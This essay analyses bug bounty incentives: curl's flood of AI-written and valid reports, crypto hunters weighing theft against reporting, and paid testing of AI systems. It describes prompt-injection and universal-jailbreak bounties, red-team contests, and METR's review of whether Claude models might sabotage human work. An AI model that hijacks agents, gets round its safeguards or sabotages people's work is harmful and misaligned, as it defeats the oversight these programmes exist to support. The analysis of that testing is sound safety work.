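curl is a free program and code library for transferring data, with around 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and online services. Its maintainers began offering bounties in April 2019, and a fund called the Internet Bug Bounty later took over the payments. By the time the bounty ended on 31 January 2026, hunters had earned over $100,000 and the project had confirmed 87 flaws, according to Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. Stenberg founded curl and still leads its development, so nearly all the figures about it come from one closely involved person. But the project has a policy of publishing even the reports it rejects, which makes its figures easier to check than most companies'.

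The bounty worked well for more than five years. In that time the project received 477 reports, of which 15.4 percent described real vulnerabilities. The first 69 rewards went to 27 people, one of whom earned 25 of them.

In 2025 the share of reports that described real vulnerabilities fell below 5 percent. About a fifth of the reports in the first half of that year were obvious AI-written nonsense, and many others were wrong in less obvious ways. Three or four members of the seven-person security team typically spent between half an hour and three hours each on a report, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. If only one report in 20 is real, the team spends 30 to 240 hours for each vulnerability it learns about, compared with 10 to 78 hours at the earlier rate.

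Hunters risked little by sending nonsense. Even a minor flaw paid about $500, and the only penalty for a rejected report was a lower reputation score on HackerOne, which doesn't deter someone who can open a new account. The people running the bots that jammed Solana in January 2022 had much the same incentive. Stenberg decided against charging an entry fee because it would be complicated to collect from people in many countries and would keep out some who had found real flaws.

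Maillart and colleagues had suggested that an overloaded company might temporarily reduce its rewards, but curl's maintainers abolished theirs. They moved their reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, which makes the effect harder to interpret. Reports fell sharply in February. On 1 March the maintainers returned to HackerOne because GitHub's system lacked features they needed, but they did not restore the rewards (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*). Reports then rose to about double the 2025 rate, and the confirmed share recovered to 15 or 16 percent (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*).

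| Period | Reward | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | Yes | 477 in five and a half years | 15.4% |
| 2025 | Yes | About two a week in the first half | Under 5% |
| February 2026, on GitHub | No | Sharp fall | No figure |
| March and April 2026, on HackerOne | No | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

The change of platform seems a more likely cause of February's fall in reports than the loss of the reward, since reports rose again once the project returned to its old platform. But AI tools were improving quickly that spring, so the comparison is far from controlled. Better tools may also explain much of the rise in quality. In an informal poll, contributors to 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they were seeing the same trend, and it is unlikely that all of those projects had recently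 ended a bounty.

curl has had a volunteer programme since February 2026, so its later record is not direct evidence about hunters who work for bounties. It does say something about the participation condition. AI has made searching so cheap that many people will do it for public credit, or perhaps to show what their tools can do.

### False reports and too many true ones

curl's problem in 2025 was false reports, and its problem in 2026 was too many true ones. If the number of reports doubles while the share of real vulnerabilities rises from under 5 percent to 15, real vulnerabilities arrive more than six times as fast.

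A true report also takes more work than a false one, which reviewers are finished with once they reject it. They have to judge how serious a real flaw is, write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code and publish a detailed advisory, and they discuss all of this with the person who found it. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) describes spending almost every working day on these tasks.

Lower rewards, entry fees and reputation scores can discourage people from sending nonsense. They are poor remedies for too many valid reports, because they can reduce the number only by keeping some real flaws out of the queue.

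Suppose a team can sort 5 reports a day and gets 7. After 30 days it is 60 reports behind, however good the reports are, and a new report waits 12 days. After 90 days the backlog is 180 reports and the wait is 36 days. A backlog of 60 contains three unread vulnerabilities if 5 percent of the reports are real and nine if 15 percent are, so the same backlog is more dangerous when the reports are better.

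The delay also outlasts the surge. If the flow drops to four reports a day after the first month, the backlog shrinks by only one report a day. The team needs another 60 days to clear it, so a one-month surge slows the team's work for three months.

A queue also produces duplicate reports, because people can keep finding a flaw until somebody fixes it. If a new person finds a given flaw every four days, a 12-day wait adds about three duplicates. Usually only the first hunter to report a flaw gets paid, so the others have less reason to come back. Slow review could therefore eventually drive hunters away, as the critics expect. Sridhar and Ng found no clear link between slow resolution and the number of valid reports, but their data end in January 2020, long before AI tools began leading many people to the same flaws.

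### How curl's maintainers ran out of time

Reports to curl kept increasing through the spring. The project received 18 within 24 hours on 14 May, about as many as it used to get in two months, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*. By late May it averaged more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg, who already worked 50-hour weeks, was working longer than ever and feared for the health of the rest of the team.

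Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* expected curl to publish more vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in 2023, 2024 and 2025 combined. The release later that month fixed 18 vulnerabilities, more than any earlier release, and one of them had been in the code for 25 years. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) lists 14 as low severity and four as medium.

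The maintainers then took a break from 1 July to 3 August, accepting vulnerability reports only from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg (2026) had announced the break two weeks earlier in *curl summer of bliss*.

On 15 September, six weeks after they reopened, they received their most serious report since 2023. A malicious server could, in rare conditions, run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. Luna Tong of Anthropic had found the flaw with OSS Scanner, a service that checks important open-source code for vulnerabilities. Although the reviewers were overloaded, Stenberg says in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and related posts that they confirmed the report within hours. They brought the next release forward by two weeks and published the fix on 14 October, along with fixes for 21 lesser flaws.

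Since 26 October the maintainers have handled flaws of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them, because minor flaws were taking up most of their time. Over 90 percent of recent submissions had been below high severity. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users get the fix, but he sees no other way to keep up.

By autumn 2026, the curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, compared with 87 in the almost seven years it paid bounties for them, according to *30 years of Internet transfers with curl* (Stenberg, 2026).

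On 5 November, another 45 claimed vulnerabilities arrived in a single email from OSS Scanner, which curl had asked to join. The team accepted five as low-severity vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. The remaining report got the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the weakness it described. When Stenberg wrote about the batch, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed. The 11 percent acceptance rate is not strictly comparable with the spring's 15 to 16 percent, because the maintainers had become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

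### Pauses in other programmes

curl's experience in 2025 was unusual. HackerOne's figures showed its reports rising sharply while those of similar paying programmes, such as Ruby, Node.js and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly.

More bug bounty programmes ran into trouble in 2026. The Internet Bug Bounty paused in March, and Node.js lost its reward money. Nextcloud, GitHub (in July) and Google (in October) also paused or reworked programmes. HackerOne still had a record third quarter, so bug hunting as a whole was not shrinking.

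The critics' third premise, that one shock keeps all checkers away together, fits the funders better than the hunters. Hunters work separately in dozens of countries, but several projects can depend on a single fund, and all of them lose their rewards when it pauses. They may also lose money for repairs. The Internet Bug Bounty used to give curl a 20 percent share for each flaw it rewarded, which provided a small income for the people fixing the flaws.

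### Could AI triage restore capacity?

AI may be able to sort the reports it has helped to produce. The team in the queue example would need to go from handling five reports a day to seven, which seems achievable.

It is probably achievable when many of the reports are false. Earlier in 2026, about 15 percent of curl's reports described vulnerabilities, another 43 percent described ordinary bugs, and the remaining 42 percent described neither. A perfect filter would remove that 42 percent and cut seven reports a day to about four, so a team that can sort five a day would keep up. In the November batch, however, only four of the 45 findings described no real problem. With reports of that quality, the same filter would let through 6.4 a day, and the backlog would grow by 41 a month instead of 60.

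A more ambitious filter would separate vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs and let the bugs wait. AI has so far done this badly on curl. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the first scan with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed, but reviewers accepted only one. Across that scan and the November batch, they accepted six of the 50 claimed vulnerabilities.

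These scans may understate what AI triage can do, because a model might be more sceptical of other people's reports than of its own findings. Human reporters exaggerate too. Some of the disagreement is about policy, since each project decides how improbable an attack must be to stop counting as a vulnerability. A model could learn those rules.

AI has helped more with demonstrating flaws. Reports now often include code that triggers the problem, and writing that code used to be one of the hardest parts of a reporter's job. Some also propose a patch, although the maintainers usually have to write their own. But AI-written reports run to hundreds of lines, so reading them takes up part of the time saved.

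AISLE (2026), a company whose AI tool curl uses to look for flaws, goes further and argues that AI both shut down curl's bounty and made it obsolete, because continuous scanning inside the project now does the same job. AISLE has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it is right that curl no longer has to pay to hear about flaws. Its claim that internal scanning can replace outsiders is less convincing. By June, according to Stenberg, the maintainers were using at least four AI tools themselves, but outsiders kept reporting real vulnerabilities, including the serious one in September.

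Faster sorting may also bring only temporary relief, because hunters have access to similar models. If AI lets the team sort eight reports a day but hunters begin sending ten, the team again falls behind by 60 reports a month. Bugs also still have to be fixed after they are sorted, and the 11 still open from the November batch had already been sorted.

### What closing a programme does to coverage

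Flaws remain in the software after a programme stops accepting reports. Anyone who found a flaw in curl on 1 July had to wait 33 days to report it. An attacker with the same AI tool could have exploited that flaw immediately, and the many duplicate reports suggest that different people's tools often find the same flaws.

September's serious flaw shows how a pause could delay a fix. The project released the fix 29 days after receiving the report. If Tong had found the flaw on 1 July and the repair had taken as long, most users would have had no fix for 62 days. The attack was very hard to carry out, so the extra month might have done no harm, but nobody could have known that before reading the report.

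No attacker is known to have taken advantage of the pause. When it ended, Stenberg did not yet know whether it had left users exposed, but he thought this unlikely. One person emailed a vulnerability report during July and got no reply. Nobody bought a support contract to keep access, which Stenberg takes as a sign that commercial users were not worried. But they had only about two weeks' notice, and a large company may need longer to approve a contract.

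The maintainers kept serving existing customers, whom they were contractually obliged to help, even when overload led them to shut out everyone else. This modestly supports the claim that a duty to act preserves coverage better than an open invitation does. However, the evidence comes from one small project, and the duty was only to handle problems, not to look for them.

A pause can also create a backlog. If hunters in the queue example held back seven reports a day for 30 days and sent them all when the programme reopened, the team would receive 210 at once. Sorting them would take 42 days even if no new ones came. curl's maintainers expected something like this and postponed their next release by two weeks. But they came back rested, and they describe the break as one of the project's best decisions in a long time. If some of them would otherwise have quit, a month without coverage may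 have been worthwhile.

Ending a reward is a much milder step than refusing reports, and at curl it did not reduce the number of reports for long. Other programmes may see a more lasting drop, because anybody can run an AI tool over curl's public code and win credit for finding a flaw in famous software, while probing a company's private systems from outside is slower and less prestigious. Google's figures also suggest that money has the strongest effect on reports of the most valuable discoveries, so a programme that stops paying could receive as many reports as before and still lose the ones it most needs. A hunter with such a discovery might also make money by using or selling it instead of reporting it for free.

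## When a checker can earn more by exploiting the fault than by reporting it

Paying hunters to search does not guarantee that they will report what they find. Someone who discovers how to empty a crypto protocol can claim the bounty, but can also steal the money or sell the flaw to a thief. The participation condition doesn't settle this choice, because the hunter has already spent the time on the search and can't get it back. The hunter reports the flaw if

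chance of payment × bounty > gain from exploiting or selling − expected punishment − reluctance

The gain is what the person expects to keep, allowing for the chance that the attack fails or exchanges freeze the coins. Expected punishment is the chance of getting caught times the cost, in money terms, of prison, forfeiture and a ruined career. Reluctance is the extra profit the person would demand before doing something they think is wrong, and for many people no amount would be enough.

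A hunter can be present without being loyal in this sense. A disloyal hunter is worse than no hunter, because the hunter becomes an attacker who knows about a flaw that would otherwise have stayed undiscovered. The participants who bid zero in MakerDAO's auctions were also present without protecting anyone, but they stayed within the auction's rules.

### Where a capped bounty stops being enough

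One programme on Immunefi, a platform that runs bounties for crypto projects, pays 10 percent of the funds a critical flaw affects, up to $1 million. Suppose a hunter has a 90 percent chance of being paid the bounty, expects to keep 20 percent of whatever they try to steal, and puts the expected punishment at $3 million. This hunter cares only about money, so reluctance is zero.

| Funds at risk | Expected bounty | Expected gain from theft, less punishment | Choice |
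|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $0.9 million | −$1 million | Report |
| $19.5 million | $0.9 million | $0.9 million | Indifferent |
| $100 million | $0.9 million | $17 million | Exploit |

The bounty stays the same when the money at risk grows tenfold to $100 million. Once more than $19.5 million is at risk, a checker does better by exploiting the fault than by reporting it. At $100 million, only a checker who would need more than $16.1 million to overcome their reluctance to exploit the fault would still report it. The punishment would probably grow with the theft too, which would raise the $19.5 million threshold.

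Removing the cap raises this hunter's expected bounty at $100 million to $9 million, but theft still pays $17 million. The amount above which theft pays more than reporting rises only to about $27 million. The cap matters more if stolen money is hard to keep. A hunter who expected to keep only 8 percent of it would never earn more from theft than from an uncapped bounty, but would earn more from theft than from the capped bounty above roughly $49 million.

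*Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) presents a formal model in which hunters and criminals compete to find the same severe flaws. In the model, a company offers a paid bounty only if the advantage of malicious hacking over ethical hacking lies between two bounds. This advantage is the expected illicit gain minus the value of a good reputation, after scaling both. If the illicit gain rises far enough, a paid programme is no longer worthwhile for the company, so raising the bounty is not always the right response to higher stakes.

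### Caps, percentages and the reward for waiting

The Immunefi standard for bounty programmes requires any reward that scales with the funds at risk to be at least 10 percent of those funds. Consensys Diligence's *Why Your Web3 Project Needs A Bug Bounty Program* (2023) gives the example of a flaw that threatens $200 million, which should earn $20 million under this rule, and raises the question of why a thief would accept a tenth of what they could steal.

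Caps keep most rewards far below that. Fortune (2024) reported that the crypto exchange Uniswap was offering up to $15.5 million for flaws in its new version, to beat the $15 million that LayerZero had offered a year earlier. Uniswap had reason to think it would rarely have to pay, since nine audits and a contest with 500 researchers had found nothing severe. Lyon (2026) reports in *XRPL branded 'cheap' for paying infinite XRP exploiter just $250K* that LlamaRisk considers a cap above $1 million sufficient for a protocol holding more than $250 million. At those thresholds, the cap is 0.4 percent of the funds, which would not satisfy the hunter in the example. The benchmark makes sense only if most hunters have other reasons to be honest.

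A percentage reward can pay a hunter to wait. Suppose someone finds a flaw in a new protocol that holds $100,000. A 10% reward would be $10,000, but if deposits grow to $5 million, the same report earns $500,000. The programme with the $1 million cap measures the funds on the day the report arrives, and it sets a minimum reward of $50,000 to discourage people from withholding reports. With that minimum, waiting increases the reward only if deposits pass $500,000. The cap also helps, since waiting longer adds nothing to the reward once deposits reach $10 million.

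Checkers who wait, though, risk someone else reporting the flaw first. *Bug Bounty Program / Reports and Rewards* (2022), the payment record of Aurora, a blockchain that runs alongside Ethereum, records that a hunter called nnez reported two critical flaws four and six days after other people had. Aurora gave nnez $50,000 as a gesture, but earlier reports might have earned $2 million.

### What projects have paid, and what they have not

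In May 2022 Aurora paid $6 million to a bug hunter called pwning.eth for reporting a flaw. Immunefi's *Aurora Inflation Spend Bugfix Review* ranks the bounty as the second-largest in history at that time. Aurora says the flaw put about $204 million of ETH at risk, along with other tokens, so even this bounty was under 3 percent of the value at risk.

In October 2026, a much smaller payment caused an argument when two hunters received $250,000 for reporting a flaw in the XRP Ledger, the blockchain of the currency XRP. Daodu (2026), in *ZachXBT Criticizes Ripple’s $250,000 Bounty for the XRP Ledger Bug*, writes that the flaw could have created 184 times XRP's supply. The crypto investigator ZachXBT called the reward cheap and warned that the next person to find a flaw might steal instead of reporting it. Lyon compares the reward with the $2 million that a hunter received in 2022 for a similar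 flaw involving ETH.

The complaint is reasonable, but XRP's total value of $86.5 billion far exceeds what a thief could have made, because the price would have collapsed as the thief sold the new coins. Deposits in lending and trading programs on the XRP Ledger came to only $41.8 million, though a thief could also have sold coins on outside exchanges. Nobody knows where between these two figures the thief's gain would have fallen, and the same uncertainty makes it hard for a project to set its bounty as a share of the funds at risk.

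Reporting a fault also earns money only if the programme pays the promised reward. A bounty hunter called al_f4lc0n says that a flaw in the blockchain Injective put more than $500 million at risk, and that its developers fixed the flaw but then stopped replying for three months. By the hunter's account, they eventually offered $50,000, a tenth of the programme's maximum, and had not paid it when Protos published *Whitehat hacker accuses Injective of ghosting after $500M bug disclosure*. Injective had not answered Protos' questions.

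The dispute is harder to judge because Immunefi's *Injective* (2025) offers "up to" $500,000 for a critical flaw, with no minimum. ENS, a naming service for Ethereum, has even looser rules. Its *Bug Bounty Program* leaves reward sizes to the developers' sole discretion and lets them change the amounts at any time. Immunefi's standard is meant to reduce this uncertainty with a signed contract that includes deadlines for responding. A hunter who has read about Injective may still put the chance of full payment well below 90 percent. If the hunter puts it at 10 percent, exploiting the flaw in the example becomes more profitable than reporting it at $15.5 million instead of $19.5 million. The change is modest because the expected punishment deters this hunter more than the capped bounty does.

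### Stealing first and negotiating afterwards

Some attackers take the money and then offer to return most of it for a reward. Greig (2026) reported one such case in *‘White hat’ hackers take $47 million bounty after $320 million crypto theft*. On 6 September 2026, people calling themselves white hats, or honest hackers, withdrew 4,000 bitcoin, worth $320 million, from the Liquid Network. They told its operator to fix the flaw, then sent back $266.5 million and kept 598.5 bitcoin, worth about $47 million. The amount they kept was three times Uniswap's record offer.

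In July 2022 Shakeeb Ahmed, a senior security engineer, twice took money from a crypto platform and then bargained over its return. According to court filings summarised in the IRS's *Former security engineer sentenced to three years in prison* (2024), he took about $9 million from one exchange and agreed to return all but $1.5 million if it did not involve the police. The exchange had offered $800,000 and then $1.3 million, according to the defence's account in Security Boulevard's *Ex-Security Engineer Gets Three Years in Prison for $12 Million Crypto Hacks* (2024). He then took $3.6 million from Nirvana Finance, turned down a "bug bounty" of up to $600,000, demanded $1.4 million and kept everything.

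| Case | Money at risk or taken | Reward | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, reported | $204 million | $6 million paid | 2.9% |
| Injective, reported | Over $500 million | $50,000 offered | 0.01% |
| Unnamed exchange, stolen | $9 million | $1.3 million offered | 14% |
| Nirvana, stolen | $3.6 million | $0.6 million offered | 17% |
| Liquid, stolen | $320 million | $47 million kept | 15% |

Five cases are too few to establish a general rate, but the gap is large and easy to explain. A project has more reason to pay a thief, who still holds its money, than an honest hunter, who has already handed over the report. This gives hunters an incentive to steal, and returning most of the money may also ease their conscience.

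However, private deals do not bind prosecutors. Ahmed received three years in prison, forfeited about $12.3 million and had to pay more than $5 million in restitution. Not every attacker wants a reward. The person who took funds from the crypto platform Poly Network in 2021 turned down its offer of $500,000, according to messages reported by Fortune (2021).

### Booms, crashes and falling tokens

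Under stress, checkers could become more likely to exploit a fault than report it because the money at risk has grown, the payer has run short of money, or the reward is paid in a token that is losing value. These causes arise in different market conditions.

The incentive to exploit a fault rather than report it grows in booms, because a bounty cap fixed in dollars becomes a smaller share of the funds at risk as deposits and prices rise. A crash reverses this. If the funds at risk in the example fell from $30 million to $15 million, the hunter would again prefer the bounty. On Injective's blockchain, total value fell from over $500 million to $280 million after the report, so the programme's fixed $500,000 maximum rose from 0.1 percent of the total to nearly 0.2 percent. No documented case shows a hunter turning to theft because a boom had made the bounty cap too small, though thieves seldom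 explain their reasons.

By contrast, payers would run short of money in a crash. That would be a clear example of wrong-way risk, but there seems to be no public case of a project defaulting on a bounty because a crash bankrupted it. The programmes that stopped paying in 2026 don't count, because they stopped after receiving too many reports. Nirvana comes close, since Ahmed had taken nearly all its money and it could probably have paid the $600,000 only out of what he returned. It soon shut down. But a theft caused the shortage, not a crash, and Ahmed was not an honest hunter waiting for payment.

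There is better evidence that crypto's other defenders have trouble raising money. Harrison (2026), in *Security Alliance’s latest funding bids lag by 88% despite on-chain crime wave*, reports that a group of security experts was struggling to raise funds during an unprecedented run of attacks. This shows donors holding back when the need was high, but it doesn't show a payer breaking a promise to a bounty hunter.

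Payment in a falling token is well documented. Aurora paid the $6 million as 1,725,000 of its own tokens, an implied price of $3.48 each, released evenly over a year from 17 May 2022. Its later payments imply prices of about $1.67 in mid-July and $1.14 in late September, a fall of two thirds in just over four months. If pwning.eth had sold each token on release, and the price had fallen steadily between those dates and then held at $1.14, the tokens would have brought in about $2.5 million. This estimate is rough because Aurora's token fees to Immunefi imply somewhat different prices.

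The fall came too late to affect pwning.eth's decision, but later hunters could see it and discount the promised reward. Aurora still paid two people $1 million each in July and another $800,000 in September, again in tokens released over a year. So hunters who found very valuable flaws kept reporting them, at least to this project. A simple remedy is to pay in stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a value of one dollar, as Injective promises to do.

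A thief's gains can also shrink in a falling market. The bitcoin that Liquid's attackers kept was worth about $35.5 million by late November, a quarter less than in September, according to CoinLab's *Liquid hackers move 598.5 stolen BTC for the first time* (2026).

### Would the people who steal ever have been checkers?

The comparison treats every bounty hunter as a potential thief, but most probably never consider stealing. By mid-2024, Immunefi had paid out more than $100 million and had over 45,000 researchers (CoinChapter, 2024). Although that averages only about $2,200 each over three years, they did not turn to theft in large numbers. But few of them will ever have found a flaw worth millions, so their loyalty is mostly untested.

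In a harder test, at Aurora, three people found one or both of two flaws that could have let them steal users' money, and all three reported them. Still, a protocol can lose everything to one disloyal finder. If 1 percent of finders would steal and ten people find the same flaw before it is fixed, the chance that at least one of them is a thief is nearly 10 percent, compared with 1 percent if the project fixes the flaw after the first report. Slow review therefore raises the risk of theft even if hunters are no less honest. The XRP Ledger's developers, by contrast, had a fix ready within three days.

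The threat of prosecution deters people who expect to be caught. Prosecutors described Ahmed's conviction as the first ever for hacking a smart contract, though such theft had been common for years. Programmes such as Injective's require proof of identity before paying, so honest hunters may have to give up the anonymity that thieves keep. A good reputation also matters less to someone who could retire on a single theft than to someone who plans to keep hunting.

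Perhaps the best objection is that thieves and bounty hunters are mostly different people looking for different flaws. *Enter the Hydra* (Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues, 2018) states that hackers often sell or exploit serious flaws instead of claiming bounties, but those hackers might not have become bounty hunters otherwise. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) models the two groups racing to find the same flaws, with a criminal's gain set at about three times a hunter's total reward. Criminals win most of the modelled races, yet in practice attackers exploit only a few percent of disclosed flaws. The paper acknowledges that the groups may largely look for different flaws, citing work by the research organisation RAND and a finding that exploited flaws differ systematically from those hunters report. The low rate of exploitation is not conclusive evidence of this, since a criminal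 can find a flaw first and never use it.

Ahmed is a partial counterexample. He had led a bounty programme at Amazon, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Crema Finance and Nirvana Finance hacker sentenced to three years imprisonment*, so he knew bounty work well, though from the side that pays. If most thieves would never have become bounty hunters, a higher bounty cap will convert few of them. It could still draw more honest people to the most dangerous flaws, as Google's higher rewards did, and make it more likely that one of them finds a flaw before a thief does.

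## Outside testers and automated monitors of AI systems

Most outside testers of AI systems are funded by fees, public salaries or donations rather than bounties, and they can usually begin only when the company that built the system gives them access. The critics' argument about rewards and costs therefore applies directly to only a small part of AI testing. A crisis could still leave the rest short of testers, but for other reasons.

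| Arrangement | What the checker earns | Duty to take part | Bounty-driven? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open bounty for model flaws | A reward for each accepted report | None | Yes |
| Red-team contest | Prizes for accepted attacks | None | Yes, if anyone may enter |
| Outside evaluator | A fee from the company, or donations | Whatever the agreement says | No |
| Government institute | Public salaries | To the government | No |
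| Automated monitor | Nothing | None, but it runs on every case the developer sends it | No |

Several of these arrangements could come under stress at once if developers raced to release new models, if several incidents happened in the same week, or if many models shared a fault. There is much less evidence about this than about crypto loans, partly because AI companies control much of what outsiders may publish.

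### What a flaw in a model earns

When OpenAI began paying for reports of security flaws in 2023, it excluded flaws in its models' behaviour. It said such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*.

OpenAI (2026) partly reversed this in March, when it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty. The programme mainly covers agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as browsing the web. It pays for flaws such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hijacks an agent by hiding instructions in text the agent will read. The bounty hunter has to show that the attack works at least half the time.

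The journalist Tom Quinn reported a top reward of $7,500 for these safety flaws, while OpenAI's security programme paid up to $100,000. In November the company raised its security rewards again. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. If the safety cap is still $7,500, the top security reward is now 23 times as large, up from 13. Google's established hunters shifted towards the flaws that paid more, and hunters who can do both kinds of work for OpenAI have a clear reason to look for security flaws.

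Some of the new money is well timed. OpenAI plans short campaigns that pay separate bonuses for testing newly launched features, which few people have examined yet. It will also raise bounties from the previous 30 days to the new rates, which gives hunters less reason to delay a report in the hope of a higher payment.

The Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI pays for the most dangerous ones through private programmes. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards to $50,000 and made the programme permanent. Hunters have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, so entry is not open, although the programme pays only for results. In the earlier version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), a universal jailbreak was a single prompt that got answers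 to five dangerous biology questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. Only the first hunter to manage it would earn the full $25,000.

A prize for the first finder becomes less attractive as more people compete for it. Suppose ten equally good hunters each spend 100 hours searching, and one of them is certain to succeed. The $25,000 prize is then worth $2,500 to each on average, or $25 an hour. If a scare about the model attracts 40 more hunters, it is worth $500 to each, or $5 an hour. Keepers in a wave of liquidations have hundreds of loans to compete for, so a newcomer reduces the others' chances less. The permanent programme has a different advantage in a crisis, because its hunters have already been through the application process, whereas the GPT-5.5 programme took applications for only two months.

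Anthropic also raised its maximum reward for jailbreaks, from $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of a safety system it had not yet released to $25,000 for breaking a system it was testing on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 2026, it opened a programme on HackerOne for jailbreaks that unlock Claude Fable 5's cyber-attack abilities, but did not name a reward in the announcement.

The same announcement proposes a scale for how severe a cyber jailbreak is. It adds up scores for how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily an attacker could learn of it. A jailbreak that helped a model find Log4Shell would have been severe in December 2021 but would score zero today, because every scanner can now find that flaw. Anthropic has not said it will tie rewards to this scale. If it did, a finding would lose value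 as other tools caught up, so hunters would have a reason to report quickly. In crypto programmes that pay a percentage of the funds at risk, hunters can sometimes earn more by waiting.

### Who enters red-team contests

Contests for breaking AI models attract far more people than their prizes alone would justify. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 researchers had more than 300,000 chats with a demo version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one week of February 2025. Four teams earned a total of $55,000, which averages about $160 per researcher, or 18 cents per chat. Some entrants may have overrated their chances, but many probably entered out of curiosity or to build a reputation.

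Gray Swan, a company that tests models for the leading AI developers, runs a permanent contest platform called the Arena. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes its largest competition so far, which ran until 2 November 2026 and offered $300,000 for prompt injections. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI funded the prizes.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the number of people able and willing to attack the best models had fallen. In 2024 contestants tried to fool chatbots, and the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, because the contestant has to set up a test environment and plant text where the agent will come across it. The Arena's online community still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking without the company's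 efforts to keep members engaged.

This fits the participation condition, since each successful attack now takes more work and some people have stopped. But the change happened over two years, as models became more robust, so it is weak evidence of how contestants would behave in a crisis. Chat channel membership is also a poor measure of how many people are testing. The fixed dates of large contests may be a bigger weakness in an emergency. A contestant who thought of a new attack on 3 November had missed the $300,000 competition, although Gray Swan keeps some beginners' challenges open between large contests.

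### Evaluators who need the company's consent

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, fits neither the bounty-driven nor the retained arrangement. It is funded by donations, and AI companies give it access to models and free tokens, the units in which they charge for use. No company pays it to be available, and it has no duty to respond when something goes wrong. None of its assessments makes a profit, so even a tripling of its costs would not change whether a particular assessment was profitable.

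METR can inspect a company's internal data only if the company agrees, whereas any keeper can liquidate an unsafe loan on Aave without permission from Aave's developers. The doubt about evaluators like METR in a crisis is whether companies will still let them in when the findings are likely to be bad.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The company was also working with SecureBio, another nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others. It wants evaluators who know how tests of advanced models can mislead, own no shares in the company and don't depend on it. METR meets the financial criteria more easily than a consulting firm that has Anthropic as a customer, but it depends on Anthropic for access.

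Government institutes also keep their staff when the work becomes unprofitable, and they too need access to models. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had promised certain government partners more early access to future models that materially advance capabilities. Early access lets testers find problems before the public can use the model. But a company that grants access voluntarily can shorten it when a competitor is about to release something.

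### Shorter tests in a race to release

There is some evidence that this happened in 2025. In April, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI had recently given some staff and outside groups only days to test new models. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which was released in 2023. One of them told the newspaper that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

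Automation can save time on a fixed set of questions. It helps less with capabilities that nobody has thought to test for, and the GPT-4 example suggests that some of these take weeks to find. The race shortened testing for OpenAI's salaried employees as well as for outsiders, so the employees' obligation to test did not protect coverage, which counts against the comparative claim.

METR's larger assessments since then have not been tied to release dates. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were already in use, might sabotage human work. Its staff saw unredacted drafts and received further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The assessment covered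 a fixed four-week period.

A fixed period protects the evaluators from a hurried launch, but it also means that a company can launch without waiting for them. On 5 November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models that Anthropic had 113 days earlier, on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The delay probably did no harm because the risk was low. If the risk had been high, the review would have come too late to provide coverage, even though it was thorough.

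### What METR could see at Anthropic and what it could publish

METR's autumn 2026 assessment of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research went deeper than its earlier assessments, but outsiders could check less of it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal figures on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic provided desks and company equipment.

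Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR could not freely use all of Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic cancelled that part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

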